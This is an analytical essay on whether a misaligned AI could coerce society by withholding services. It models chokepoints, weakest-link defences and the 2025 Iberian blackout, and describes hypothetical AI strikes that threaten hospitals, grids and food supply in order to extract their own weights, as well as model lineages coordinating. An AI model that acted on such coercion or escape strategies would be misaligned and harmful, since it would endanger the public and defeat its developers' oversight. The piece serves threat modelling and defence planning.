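# Does coercion by withholding AI services need broad control or one indispensable function?

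## The two claims and what coercion requires

Service denial means deliberately stopping or reducing a service that other people depend on. Dockers do it when they strike, and a gas company does it when it cuts off a neighbouring country. Service denial becomes coercion when it is meant to make someone give something up. Coercion means getting people to comply by threatening harm that they can end or avoid by complying.

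AI risk researchers worry that the party withholding the service could be a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024), a paper on how developers might argue that their systems are safe, describes a scenario in which hospitals, electric grids and food suppliers come to depend on AI systems that then go on strike. The systems privately threaten to take infrastructure down unless the developers help them copy their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) off the company's servers. Both a sudden loss of infrastructure and giving in to the threat could be catastrophic.

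Forecasts of heavy dependence on AI are common. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), for example, compares future AI infrastructure to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. But we can't tell from dependence alone how much an AI would have to control before it could coerce people by threatening to withhold its services.

### The two claims

One answer is that it would have to control a great deal. Call this the broad-control claim:

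1. When a provider stops working, the harm lasts only until somebody else does the work.
2. For nearly everything society needs, somebody else can take over before the harm becomes unacceptable.
3. An AI can therefore keep the harm going only if it also controls most of the providers to which customers would otherwise turn.
4. So an AI's threat to stop working is weak unless it controls most of the services that could replace one another.

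All of this depends on customers being able to switch in time. If they can, an AI that runs one bank's payments or one hospital's rota has little leverage when it threatens to stop working.

The opposing answer is the chokepoint claim:

1. If the harm from a stoppage becomes unacceptable before anybody can restore a minimum service, the target cannot wait the stoppage out.
2. At least one function is like this. Likely candidates are grid balancing (keeping electricity supply equal to demand from moment to moment) and payments clearing (working out what banks owe one another so that they can settle up).
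3. An AI that controls such a function can do harm that the target cannot wait out, even if people or other systems run everything else.
4. So control of one such function is enough for coercion.

This argument hangs on there being some function for which customers *cannot* switch in time.

The two claims disagree about less than they seem to. Both treat a stoppage as a race between harm and replacement, and they part over a question of fact, which is whether there is any function for which replacement loses the race. Somebody could quite consistently accept the broad-control claim for taxis and office software and the chokepoint claim for electricity. (Economists would say that a society with many substitutes for a service has a best-shot defence, where one success is enough, and that a society which needs every one of its functions to hold has a weakest-link defence, only as good as its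 least protected part.)

Clymer and colleagues lean slightly towards broad control, since they list the strike among strategies that need "buy-in from many AI subsystems". But they don't argue that a strike by a single system in the right place would fail.

Each argument also has a weakness apart from its main premise. In the broad-control claim, it is the word "most". If a provider with a third of the market stops work and its rivals have no spare capacity, a third of the customers go without, however many rivals there are. The last step of the chokepoint claim infers that someone who can do terrible harm can also get their way, but many people have had the first ability without the second.

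### What "in time" means

The economist Friedrich Hayek allowed for both claims in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), where he asked when a refusal to serve somebody counts as coercion. He thought it almost never does. A buyer who dislikes one dealer's terms can go to another, and even a monopolist coerces nobody by withholding something people can do without. For example, a famous painter who will paint portraits only for a very high fee coerces nobody. Hayek's exception is the owner of a spring in an oasis. People have settled there assuming that water will always be available at a reasonable price. Then, perhaps because a second spring dries up, they find that they must do whatever the owner demands or die.

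The second spring matters because the settlers may have had a good substitute when they arrived, and the chokepoint formed after they had built their houses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises a similar concern about people who hand work to AI and then lose the knowledge they would need to take it back.

Hayek thought such cases very exceptional, and his test for them was whether the service is crucial to a person's existence or to what that person most values. Ronald Hamowy, in *Hamowy’s Critique of Hayek’s Concept of Freedom*, challenged this test with the example of a host who will invite a guest to dinner only if the guest washes all the silver and china afterwards. If the guest cares enormously about social prestige, the host is coercing the guest by Hayek's definition, which seems silly. Hamowy has a point, because a test that depends on what the victim happens to value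 will count some very odd cases as coercion.

Measuring in hours and days helps, and a few terms make that possible.

A *function* is a task that society needs done continuously, whoever performs it, such as collecting a town's rubbish. A *provider* is a firm, workforce or AI system that performs a function, alone or alongside others, such as the contractor that collects the rubbish. The distinction matters because a provider can go bankrupt without the function stopping, if another contractor takes over the next day.

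*Substitution time* is how long it takes other providers, or people working by hand, to restore the minimum service needed. If a school's boiler breaks in January, the substitution time is the afternoon it takes to bring in electric heaters, not the six weeks until a new boiler arrives. *Tolerance time* is how long society can do without the function before the harm becomes unacceptable. A household, for example, might tolerate a fortnight without a washing machine but only a day without running water.

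A *chokepoint* is a function, or a provider's place in it, whose substitution time is longer than its tolerance time. Suppose an island has one bridge and three days of food in its shops. The bridge is a chokepoint if arranging a ferry takes a week, but its closure is only a nuisance if that takes two days. The bridge need not remain a chokepoint, because the islanders can store more food or sign a standing contract with a ferry company.

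Some of Hamowy's problem remains, because somebody still has to judge what is "unacceptable". But people can argue about whether a city can cope with three days without card payments in a way that they can't argue about how much a guest values a party.

The last term, *model lineage*, matters only for AI. It means a family of AI models that share a base model or training and may therefore fail or misbehave together. For example, a bank's chatbot and an airline's chatbot can have different names but run on the same underlying model. A customer would count two providers, yet one flaw in that model could disable both. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), suggests that copies of a misaligned system could also coordinate and share information much more effectively than groups of humans do.

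That suggestion bears on a debate among trade unionists about chokepoints among workers. The historian John Womack holds that workers get their leverage from their position in production. New Politics' *Labor Power and Strategy* quotes him as writing, "I argue not about skills but about positions". On this view, a union should organise the few places where workers can break the chain of production. *How Can Workers Organize Against Capital Today?* (2023) reviews his critics' replies. Katy Fox-Hodess answers that strategic power is "deeply rooted in associational power", the power workers have from being organised together, and Jack Metzgar calls a strict focus on strategic positions impractical.

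For human workers, the critics seem right to insist on organisation, because a dozen crane drivers acting alone are easy to sack. Their objection applies less clearly to AI. If Carlsmith is right about copies, a model lineage might start with the solidarity that unions take decades to build.

### Coercion, brute force and damage

The standard account of coercion comes from *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, distinguishes taking what you want from making someone give it to you. Taking it is brute force, which depends on being stronger than the other side regardless of their wishes, whereas coercion works entirely through those wishes. Hurting people gains the coercer nothing directly, so the pain is useful only if the victims see it coming and can avoid it by complying.

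Suppose an AI controls a power grid and leaves a city equally dark in three different cases. If it diverts the city's electricity to its own data centres, that is brute force, because it gets the electricity without needing anyone's agreement. If it blacks out the city until the government hands over a data centre, that is coercion. If it blacks out the city because of a bug, that is damage. Schelling found the difference between brute force and coercion "as often in the intent as in the instrument", and used the German offensive at Verdun as his example. The offensive was brute force if the Germans wanted to remove French soldiers as a military obstacle, but coercion if they wanted to make the loss of so many sons and husbands unbearable, so that France would welcome surrender.

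(Military officers tend to dislike this way of talking, as Tami Davis Biddle notes in *Coercion Theory* (2020), because to them it smacks of blackmail. For a threat to withhold electricity, blackmail is about the right word.)

Schelling also observed that successful threats are the ones nobody has to carry out. When a threat fails, the stoppage happens and is investigated, but when it works, a minister changes a policy and the public may never hear why. Counting famous stoppages therefore tends to understate how often threats succeed.

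Coercion also depends on who is harmed. Schelling writes that the early raids on London in 1940 were pure violence to the people under the bombs, but to Churchill they were a cause of inefficiency, and fear of a few casualties was not going to coerce him. A stoppage of AI services likewise hurts shoppers and patients first, while the people who can meet the demand may be in a building with its own generator.

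Service denial does sometimes work. Schelling gives two examples in *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book. Landlords who want a tenant out rarely use strong-arm methods, since it is easier to turn off the water and electricity and wait. In June 1945, French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans and had announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended absolutely on those supplies, and the message worked. Truman needed only one supply line for which the French had no replacement, rather than broad control of anything in France. This gives some support to the chokepoint claim, though he also had the most powerful army in western Europe behind him.

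Schelling's name for a threat meant to make somebody *do* something is compellence, as against deterrence, which is meant to stop somebody from starting. An AI that demands its own weights is in the compellence business, and that is the harder business. Drawing on both chapters, a coercer of this sort needs five things:

1. Harm that hurts enough. Complying has to cost the target less than the harm would, so the size of the demand matters as much as the size of the blackout. Small demands are easy. A firm that controls an online gateway which people cannot do without can extract personal data by threatening to lock them out, an example from *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on how AI systems can benefit or wrong people. Nobody would surrender a country to get back into an account.
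2. A clear demand, with a deadline. "Stop" is easy to understand, while "cooperate" could mean anything. If the deadline is too short the target cannot comply, and if it is too long the target need not bother. A fast-moving crisis leaves room only for demands that the target can meet fast.
3. A believable threat. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The mate laughs, because a man with a cut throat can't tell them. An AI that threatens to bring down the grid that powers its own computers has the pirate's problem. Compellence often means starting the harm and keeping it up until the target yields, so the coercer has to be able to bear it too.
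4. A believable promise to stop. If handing over one data centre only brings a demand for a second, there is no reason to hand over the first. The coercer also has to be *able* to stop, which makes a stoppage that nobody can reverse a poor tool.
5. Survival of the target's response. Schelling points out that willingness to hurt depends on how much the other side can hurt back. Employers can sack strikers, and an AI company has an option that no employer has. In Bayesian Investor's *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line?* (2026), the blogger Peter McCluskey argues that the simplest AI strikes would fail because the company would restore the system from backups, unless the restored copies joined the strike as well. He later added that he had underestimated how well AI systems could already communicate with one another, which makes that exception look less remote.

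Control of one indispensable function lets a coercer harm the target and puts some pressure on the target to act quickly. It does not make the coercer's promise to stop the harm more credible, and it may provoke a more forceful response, since a government that cannot wait has a strong reason to shut the AI down.

### Five questions for every case

Strikes, software crashes and supply cut-offs can look much alike to the people standing in the queue. The same five questions, put to each case, separate them:

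1. What share of the function did the provider control? Severe harm from a provider with a small share counts against the broad-control claim, unless the other providers belonged to the same model lineage or stopped for the same reason.
2. How fast did substitutes arrive? The answer should cover improvised ones, such as managers working the night shift or shopkeepers writing down debts in a notebook, because substitution time runs only until the minimum service is back.
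3. How much harm did the stoppage do, and how soon? A large bill that arrives over six months is a different thing from a hospital without power by evening.
4. Was there a demand? An accident can reveal a chokepoint, but it cannot show that anybody would have given in.
5. What did the target do? It may have complied, waited, found a way round or hit back. Compliance is the best evidence that coercion worked, provided that the target wasn't already looking for an excuse to do what the coercer wanted.

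## Weakest-link and best-shot defence in a simple model

The five questions apply to one function at a time. But a society needs electricity, water and payments, and it usually has several providers for each, so its safety depends on how these functions and providers combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described three rules for combining people's efforts to provide something that benefits all of them. Under the sum rule, the result depends on everyone's total effort. Under the minimum rule, or weakest link, it depends on the smallest effort anyone makes, and under the maximum rule, or best shot, it depends on the largest.

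In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian explains the rules with city walls. The sum rule applies if a city has one wall whose strength depends on the builders' total work. The minimum rule applies if the enemy will come over the wall at its lowest point. The maximum rule applies if the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

### Who free-rides

People free-ride when they enjoy a result while leaving the work to others, and how much they do this depends on the rule for combining their efforts. In Varian's model, each person values a working system but gives up something for each unit of effort. More effort makes the system more likely to work, but each extra unit helps less than the last, so each person would stop at some level of effort.

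Suppose two hospitals share a backup generator. Alone, the first would do ten hours of maintenance a week and the second would do six. Under the sum rule, once the first has done its ten hours, the second has no reason to add any. The hospital with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. Varian finds the same under the maximum rule.

Now suppose that each hospital looks after one half of a shared water pipe, which is the minimum rule. Neither gains anything by keeping its half in better order than the other half, so each matches the other, up to six hours. The hospital that cares least sets the standard for both. (They could also get stuck at two hours each, or at none, because neither gains by moving alone. Varian thinks six the likely outcome, since both prefer it.)

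Under the sum rule the hospitals do less maintenance than they would if they decided together, because the one that does the work ignores the benefit to the other. If people differ in how hard they find the work, adding more of them makes a sum-rule system more reliable, since somebody will probably find it easy, but makes a weakest-link system less reliable, since somebody will probably find it hard.

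Laboratory subjects behave roughly as the theory predicts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot. When subjects contributed in turn, the results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules. When they had to submit sealed contributions simultaneously, which is harder, they got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal.

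This counts against the claim that coercion needs broad control. Somebody has to pay for the spare capacity that lets other providers take over in time, and spare capacity follows the sum rule or the maximum rule, where free riding is worst. Each of five payment firms, for example, would prefer that one of the other four keep idle servers and trained staff for an emergency. A country could therefore have many providers but little spare capacity, even without an attack.

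### One attacker and many fronts

Varian also briefly considers an attacker on a single front, where the chance of failure depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If defending is a small burden relative to what the defender has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the attacker's burden is smaller relative to its own stake, the defender has to make its maximum effort, and the attacker does just enough to keep the defender at that level.

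The defender's position gets much worse when there are many fronts. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. Clark and Konrad find that the defender is at a considerable disadvantage. If there are enough fronts, its payoff falls to zero even if it has an advantage at each of them, and with some probability it surrenders without making any effort. As a simple illustration, a defender with a 90% chance of holding each of twenty fronts, independently, has only a 12% chance of holding them all.

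That arithmetic leaves out strategy, since each side wants to guess where the other will put its forces. Games of this kind are called Colonel Blotto games. Two players divide their resources among several contests, and whoever puts more into a contest wins it. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), a survey of these games for control engineers, gives a formula for the case where the defender must win every contest. It uses a variant called the General Lotto game, in which a player may sometimes exceed its budget if it keeps to it on average.

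Let the defender's budget be X, the attacker's budget Y and the number of targets n. If both play as well as they can, the defender's chance of holding every target is

- 1 − nY/(2X), if X is at least nY;
- X/(2nY), if X is less than nY.

The defender does exactly as well as it would in an ordinary General Lotto game against an opponent with n times the attacker's budget. A defender with ten times the attacker's resources (X = 10, Y = 1) succeeds 95% of the time with one target to defend, 50% with ten, and 25% with twenty.

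*Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) gives the strategies that produce these numbers. With ten targets, the defender draws a random number between 0 and 2 and puts that amount on every target, which uses 10 units on average. The attacker also draws a random number between 0 and 2 but puts that amount on one randomly chosen target, which uses 1 unit on average. Whoever drew the higher number wins, so each side wins half the time.

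With one target, the defender has enough resources to draw from 0 to 20. The attacker can match that range only by not attacking nine times out of ten, and it wins half of the attacks it does make, so it succeeds 5% of the time. With twenty targets, the defender can't keep up with the attacker. It has enough resources to cover them all only half the time and leaves them all undefended the other half. It wins half of the times it defends, so it succeeds 25% of the time.

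This result may depend on letting an attacker with a budget of 1 spend as much as 20 on a single attack. If neither side may ever exceed its budget, a defender with 10 can put 1 on each of ten targets, and an attacker with 1 can never win, since ties go to the defender. The defender's chance rises from 50% to 100%. With twenty targets, the defender can fully cover only ten, so an attacker who spends everything on one target at random wins at least half the time. The defender's disadvantage therefore remains under strict budgets, but it appears only with more targets and sets in more suddenly.

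Which version fits depends on whether an attacker can save up resources for a single attack. Someone planning to disable a computer system can perhaps put years of preparation into one attempt, whereas an army with a fixed number of soldiers can't field twenty times that number by waiting.

Attackers in the General Lotto game hit only one target at a time, while in Clark and Konrad's game they attack every front. They differ because the higher effort always wins in the first game, whereas in the second each side's chance of winning a front depends on its share of the total effort spent there, so a small effort sometimes succeeds.

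Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010), in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, had people play both versions. Where the higher effort always won, attackers went for a single random target more than 80% of the time, as the theory predicts. Where luck played a part, their best strategy was to attack every target, but they still attacked only one almost 45% of the time. The later version of the study, *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018), adds that attackers spent more and won more often as the prize grew. If real attackers behave like these players, they will often attack a single target even when that isn't their best strategy.

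### Weakest links made of best shots

So far the model has treated each target separately, but electricity, water and payments may each have several providers. Society has a weakest-link defence across its functions, but each function needs only enough working providers. Defence within a function is best-shot if one provider can carry the whole load, and closer to the sum rule if capacity matters.

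Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, analyse almost exactly this structure. Their defender must preserve all of several networks. Some networks fail if a single target is lost, while others survive as long as one target does. Both sides pay for the forces they use. To knock out a network of the second kind, the attacker has to win every target in it, which corresponds to the claim that coercion needs broad control.

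In the model, the defender's exposure is a sum to which each function adds 1/k, where k is the number of providers that could perform it alone. Twenty functions with one provider each have an exposure of 20, and adding a second provider for each cuts it to 10. The defender has the upper hand only if it values success more than the attacker does by a factor greater than the exposure.

Suppose that nineteen of the twenty functions have ten providers each and the last has only one. The nineteen add 1.9 to the exposure and the last adds 1, for a total of 2.9. If the attacker is the stronger party, it targets the last function 34% of the time and each of the others about 3% of the time. Adding a second provider to the last function would reduce the exposure from 2.9 to 2.4, while adding an eleventh provider to the nineteen would hardly help.

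Here, though, a provider either can carry the whole load or can't, and most real providers can carry some of it. The following formula allows for that. (It is the report's own illustration, with invented numbers, and not a published result.)

Let the normal output of a function be 1, and let the coercer provide a share s of it. If the coercer stops, the other providers still supply 1 − s. Suppose that they can expand by a fraction g within the tolerance time, which brings them to (1 − s)(1 + g). If the minimum service that society needs is m, the function fails when

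(1 − s)(1 + g) < m.

Rearranging this gives the share that the coercer has to exceed:

s* = 1 − m/(1 + g).

A provider with more than this share occupies a chokepoint. A provider with less can cause inconvenience, but the target can wait.

| Invented example | Minimum service (m) | Expansion by others (g) | Share needed (s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis, with many idle cars | 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Bread, from bakeries that can add shifts | 0.85 | 0.5 | 43% |
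| Bread, from bakeries already working flat out | 0.85 | 0 | 15% |
| Grid balancing, with almost no reserve | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |

Both claims thus follow from one formula. The taxi firm has to control two-thirds of the taxis in town before its strike leaves people stranded, just as the broad-control claim would have it. But whoever withdraws a little over 1% of the supply from a grid with no slack can bring it below what it needs. (The 1% is only as good as the invented reserve behind it, and for a real grid one would have to put in the real reserve margin.)

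In the broad-control claim, "most" means more than half of a function, and the coercer needs that much only if 1 + g is greater than 2m. When society needs 85% of normal service, that condition requires the other providers to be able to expand by more than 70% in time. Some can, such as a half-empty warehouse, but I doubt that many hospitals can.

Time matters in the model because g grows with it. In an hour the bakeries can do very little, in a week they can add shifts, and in a year somebody can build a new bakery. Anything that lengthens the tolerance time, such as a full freezer, therefore gives g longer to grow and raises the share that a coercer needs. The value of g should include only capacity that the stranded customers can reach in time, so it should exclude idle ambulances at the other end of the country when somebody needs one in the next ten minutes.

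At its extremes, the formula reduces to cases described earlier. If any one surviving provider could carry the whole load, g would be very large and s* would be close to 100%, which is a pure best-shot defence. If no provider can expand and society needs all of the service, s* is zero, and losing any provider is enough to make the defence fail.

### Five lineages and twenty functions

A coercer needs to pass the threshold in only one function, so its ability to coerce depends on how the functions are spread among providers. A second illustration, also the report's own, shows how little overall market share a coercer can need.

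Suppose that five equally large model lineages run 20 essential functions, and that people cannot take over any of those functions in time. Each function uses one lineage, chosen at random. The chance that a given lineage is not chosen for a given function is 0.8, so the chance that it is not chosen for any of the 20 is 0.8^20, or about 1%. It therefore has about a 99% chance of being the sole provider of at least one function, and on average it is the sole provider of four.

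This lineage has only a fifth of the market, far short of "most". Adding more lineages helps less than one might hope. With twenty equal lineages instead of five, each still has a 64% chance of being the sole provider of something, and at least one always is.

Giving each function a backup does much more. Let each function use two different lineages, either of which can carry the load. No single lineage can now stop anything. Two lineages acting together still can, if some function relies on exactly those two. Five lineages make ten possible pairs, so a given pair misses a given function with probability 0.9 and misses all twenty with probability 0.9^20, or 12%. The pair can therefore stop at least one function with a probability of 88%. (Kovenock and Roberson (2015) find something similar for attacks on networks, where the attacker strikes one minimal set of points whose loss disconnects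 the whole.)

This result depends heavily on the condition that either lineage can carry the load. Suppose the two lineages split each function equally and society needs 85% of normal service. By the formula above, each must be able to expand by at least 70% when the other stops. If neither can expand at, all, the threshold is 15%, and either lineage can stop the function because each has 50%. A second provider with no spare capacity therefore strengthens the coercer's position, since a given lineage now has a part in eight functions on average instead of four and can bring any of them below the minimum.

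Varian's free-rider problem recurs here. Spare capacity costs money every day but is useful only when the other provider stops, so each of the two has a reason to leave it to the other. A government that counts providers will miss this problem unless it also checks how much more service each could supply within a day.

### How far to trust the numbers

The lineages may not be independent. Suppose that two of the five share a base model and nobody has noticed. What looks like a pair of lineages is then a single one, and the 88% becomes the chance that this one lineage can stop at least one function by itself. Even without a shared base, two lineages might fail together because they run in the same data centre. (Whether copies of an AI would actually act together is a further question, about how they behave.)

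The assumption of random assignment is also too optimistic. If one lineage is better than the rest at controlling power stations, most power companies will buy it, and the functions that are hardest to replace may all end up with the same provider.

The General Lotto formula treats all targets as equal, so its attacker picks one at random. A real coercer would look for the function with the lowest threshold and the shortest tolerance time. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn relax this assumption by giving the attacker different budgets for different types of attack. They also let some of the defender's resources work against more than one type, which turns out to be valuable.

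In one of their examples, the attacker has a budget of 3 for the first type of attack and 1 for the second. If the defender has 2 units of a resource that works only against the first type and 10 units of another that works only against the second, their formula gives the defender a 31% chance of success. If the second resource also works against the first type, at 80% effectiveness, the defender can use a little over half of it against that type, and the chance of success rises to about 66%. Staff who know how to run several functions by hand would be a flexible resource of this kind, and a country might get more from them than from a separate backup for each function.

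The game also has no repair, so a breach is final, whereas people eventually restore most real services. The best way to allow for this is probably to count only chokepoints in n. If a society has twenty essential functions but can restore eighteen of them in time, then n is 2, and a defender with ten times the attacker's budget has a 90% chance of holding out, rather than the 25% it would have if n were 20.

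Withholding a function also differs from attacking it. The attacker in these games has to overpower a defence, but a provider that stops work does not, because its customers have already given it control of the function. The budgets in the General Lotto formula therefore fit best at an earlier stage, when an AI is trying to gain control of a function or disable the alternatives. Once it has control, the threshold s* is the better guide.

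Finally, a breach counts as victory in these games, but a coercer wins only if the target complies. With twenty targets, the attacker in the example gets through 75% of the time. If one breach in five led to compliance, coercion would succeed 15% of the time. That figure could be too low, since the most successful threats work without a breach. But the games also leave out retaliation, so the worst outcome for Kovenock and Roberson's attacker is wasting the forces it sent.

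## Electricity balancing and the Iberian blackout of April 2025

Grid balancing is one of the most likely chokepoints, and mainland Spain and Portugal went without it for most of a day on 28 April 2025. Nobody demanded anything in return for restoring power, so the blackout can't show whether a government would give in. But it provides real figures for how quickly an outage causes harm and how long people take to restore a grid.

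### How operators keep supply equal to demand

The wires of a power grid store almost no electricity, so power stations have to feed in as much as customers use at every moment, plus what the wires lose as heat. Batteries and reservoirs help, but somebody has to fill and empty them at the right times.

Engineers use the frequency of a grid's alternating current to tell how well supply matches demand. In Europe the current normally completes 50 cycles a second, and the heavy rotors inside conventional power stations turn in step with it. When customers use more power than the stations supply, the difference comes from the rotors' kinetic energy, so the rotors slow down and the frequency drops. When supply exceeds demand, the rotors speed up and the frequency rises. A large drop is dangerous because power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which worsens the shortage.

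The inertia of the rotors slows the drop in frequency for the first few seconds. Meanwhile, power stations and batteries that operators pay to hold capacity back automatically raise their output, and should reach their full response within about half a minute. Slower reserves take over in the following minutes, which frees the fast ones for the next accident. If the frequency keeps falling, relays cut off whole blocks of customers to keep the rest of the grid running, which engineers call load shedding.

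Planners size the fast reserves of the continental European grid to survive the sudden loss of 3 GW, roughly the output of two or three large nuclear reactors. Demand varies with the hour and the season but is typically roughly 300 GW, so a 3 GW loss is about 1% of load. That happens to match the invented reserve used to set the 1% threshold for grid balancing in the share formula.

Withdrawing 2% of the supply would not necessarily black out the continent, though. Operators can shed load to bring demand down to the smaller supply, then rotate the cuts among districts for days, as happened in Texas in 2021. People would be cold and angry, but most of the grid would still work.

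Each country usually has one transmission system operator, such as Red Eléctrica in Spain or REN in Portugal, which runs the high-voltage network and balances electricity in its own area. Operators don't choose who generates the electricity. Power plants offer their output on a market, and the operator then checks that the result is compatible with a secure supply (Red Eléctrica, 2025). A country can therefore have hundreds of electricity providers but only one provider of balancing. Losing that provider's balancing causes a blackout, whereas there is a shortage if a generating company stops work.

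Operators also have to control voltage. Frequency is nearly the same from Lisbon to Warsaw, but voltage varies from place to place. It depends largely on reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields in equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long lines supply reactive power when they carry little load, so voltage tends to rise at those times.

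*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, divides the tools for controlling voltage into manual and automatic ones. Staff connect and disconnect lines, adjust transformers, and switch shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Power stations and certain converters respond automatically.

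### From the first swings to the collapse

A panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout, led by an Austrian and a Hungarian whose own grids had stayed on. It published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), which summarises the findings, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, most of them related to voltage.

It was an ordinary spring morning, with a lot of solar power in south-west Spain. The voltage varied noticeably from 10:30. A power station unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica checked the system that morning and decided it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day.

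In the half-hour before the blackout, power, voltage and frequency twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. The Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure by switching on more lines, reducing the flow from Spain to France and changing how the direct-current link between the two countries worked. These steps stopped the swings but also left the lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage.

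Connecting more shunt reactors would have helped lower the voltage. Staff had disconnected some during the swings, when the voltage was low, and by 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026, press briefing slides), manual switching was too slow to connect the rest in time.

The next minute and a half went as follows. The figure for the first fall in output comes from pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026), and the rest from the two ENTSO-E presentations.

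| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Output from large renewable plants in Spain fell by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in the Granada region disconnected, taking 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnected, a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected, a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding began |
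| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stopped carrying power to France |

The plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage, and the higher voltage caused more plants to disconnect.

Plants that were still running did too little to hold the voltage down. Most Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Several conventional power stations, which were responsible for voltage control, at critical moments delivered less than 75% of what the operator had asked for.

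Spain also allowed its 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV, close to the level at which plants disconnect, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Protection at some plants was set to act earlier than the rules permitted. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections broke the requirements, though the panel could not establish why most of the plants in these early losses had disconnected. Some owners had kept no fault records.

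Spain and Portugal lost their entire electrical load, 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Nearby French border areas lost power briefly, according to a German university's report, FAU (2025).

### A voltage failure, and what it can test

The blackout began with a voltage problem rather than a shortage of power. The panel calls it the first blackout of this kind in Europe. Balancing failed only in the last few seconds, when so many plants had disconnected that the frequency also collapsed.

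Spain lost about 2.5 GW of generation before the point of no return, less than the 3 GW loss that the continental grid should survive. If the only problem had been a gap between supply and demand, the automatic reserves should have covered it. The blackout therefore doesn't show how much generation somebody would have to withhold to overwhelm the reserves.

The blackout was also not a fair test of load shedding, because load shedding is the standard remedy for a shortage of power and the problem here was overvoltage. The automatic schemes in both countries worked as designed, in that they cut off customers when the frequency fell. But cutting off customers reduces the power flowing through the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

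The early losses of about 2.5 GW were only about 8% of the load that the two countries eventually lost, but no company with 8% of the market brought down the rest. The other plants had many different owners, yet they disconnected over about ten seconds because they faced the same rising voltage and had protection that reacted in much the same way.

A regulator who counted solar farms in south-west Spain would have found many independent providers, but would have missed the similarities in how they handled reactive power and when they disconnected. In the same way, a regulator who counted AI vendors could miss a shared model lineage.

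The Iberian blackout is much better evidence about what happens once balancing has stopped, because the consequences are similar whether the trouble began with voltage or frequency. People get stuck in lifts either way, and engineers have to restart a dead grid in much the same way.

### Half a day to restart

Most power stations need electricity from the grid before they can produce any. After a total blackout, engineers can bring in power from a neighbouring country or do a black start, which uses the few stations, often hydroelectric, that can start by themselves. Either way, they first energise a small area, connect some customers to it so that generation has a matching load, and extend it bit by bit. If they go too fast, the area loses power again and they have to start over.

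Spain used both methods. Red Eléctrica had power from France at the Hernani substation by 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse, and the line from Morocco was back soon after 13:00. Power Peak Digest, another trade publication, reports that eight black-start islands were running in Spain by 15:30, after some first attempts failed. By about 17:00, parts of ten Spanish regions had electricity again. Portugal's only land border is with Spain, so it had no live neighbour to draw power from. It restarted from two of its own power stations, the first after 16:00 Spanish time, and later got help from Spain.

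Portugal's transmission system was fully back at 00:22 Spanish time, just under 12 hours after the collapse. Spain's was back at 04:00, after about 15 and a half hours. Red Eléctrica says 99.95% of demand had returned by 07:00.

This was fast for such a large area, and about in line with Italy's 2003 blackout, which left some 56 million people without power for up to 12 hours. Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, which also supervises energy, inspected nine hydroelectric stations and a distribution company afterwards. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the CNMC judged the recovery "swift and effective". The regulator also found that the country had never fully tested the restart process on which the recovery depended, and that some of the stations in the plan were unavailable on the day, so the operator had to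 use others.

On this evidence, the substitution time is between a few hours and sixteen hours, depending on where a customer lives and what counts as a minimum service. For some people the tolerance time is far shorter. In Portugal, a 77-year-old woman who depended on a ventilator at home died after its battery ran out. At least seven people also died in Spain, from causes including a candle fire and fumes from a household generator. About 35,000 passengers needed rescuing from trains and metros. But hospitals mostly kept working because they had generators, and many people in Madrid spent the afternoon on café terraces in a rather festive mood.

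Grid balancing is a chokepoint for anyone who needs a machine to breathe and has no backup. Whether it is one for society as a whole depends on what harm counts as unacceptable. Eight deaths and a loss that Spanish employers estimated at €1.6 billion are serious harm, but modern states absorb harm of this kind without changing their policies. On balance, the evidence seems to favour calling grid balancing a chokepoint, because every further hour without power would have brought more deaths and more failing batteries, although in this case power returned within a day.

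### Forecasts, advice and control

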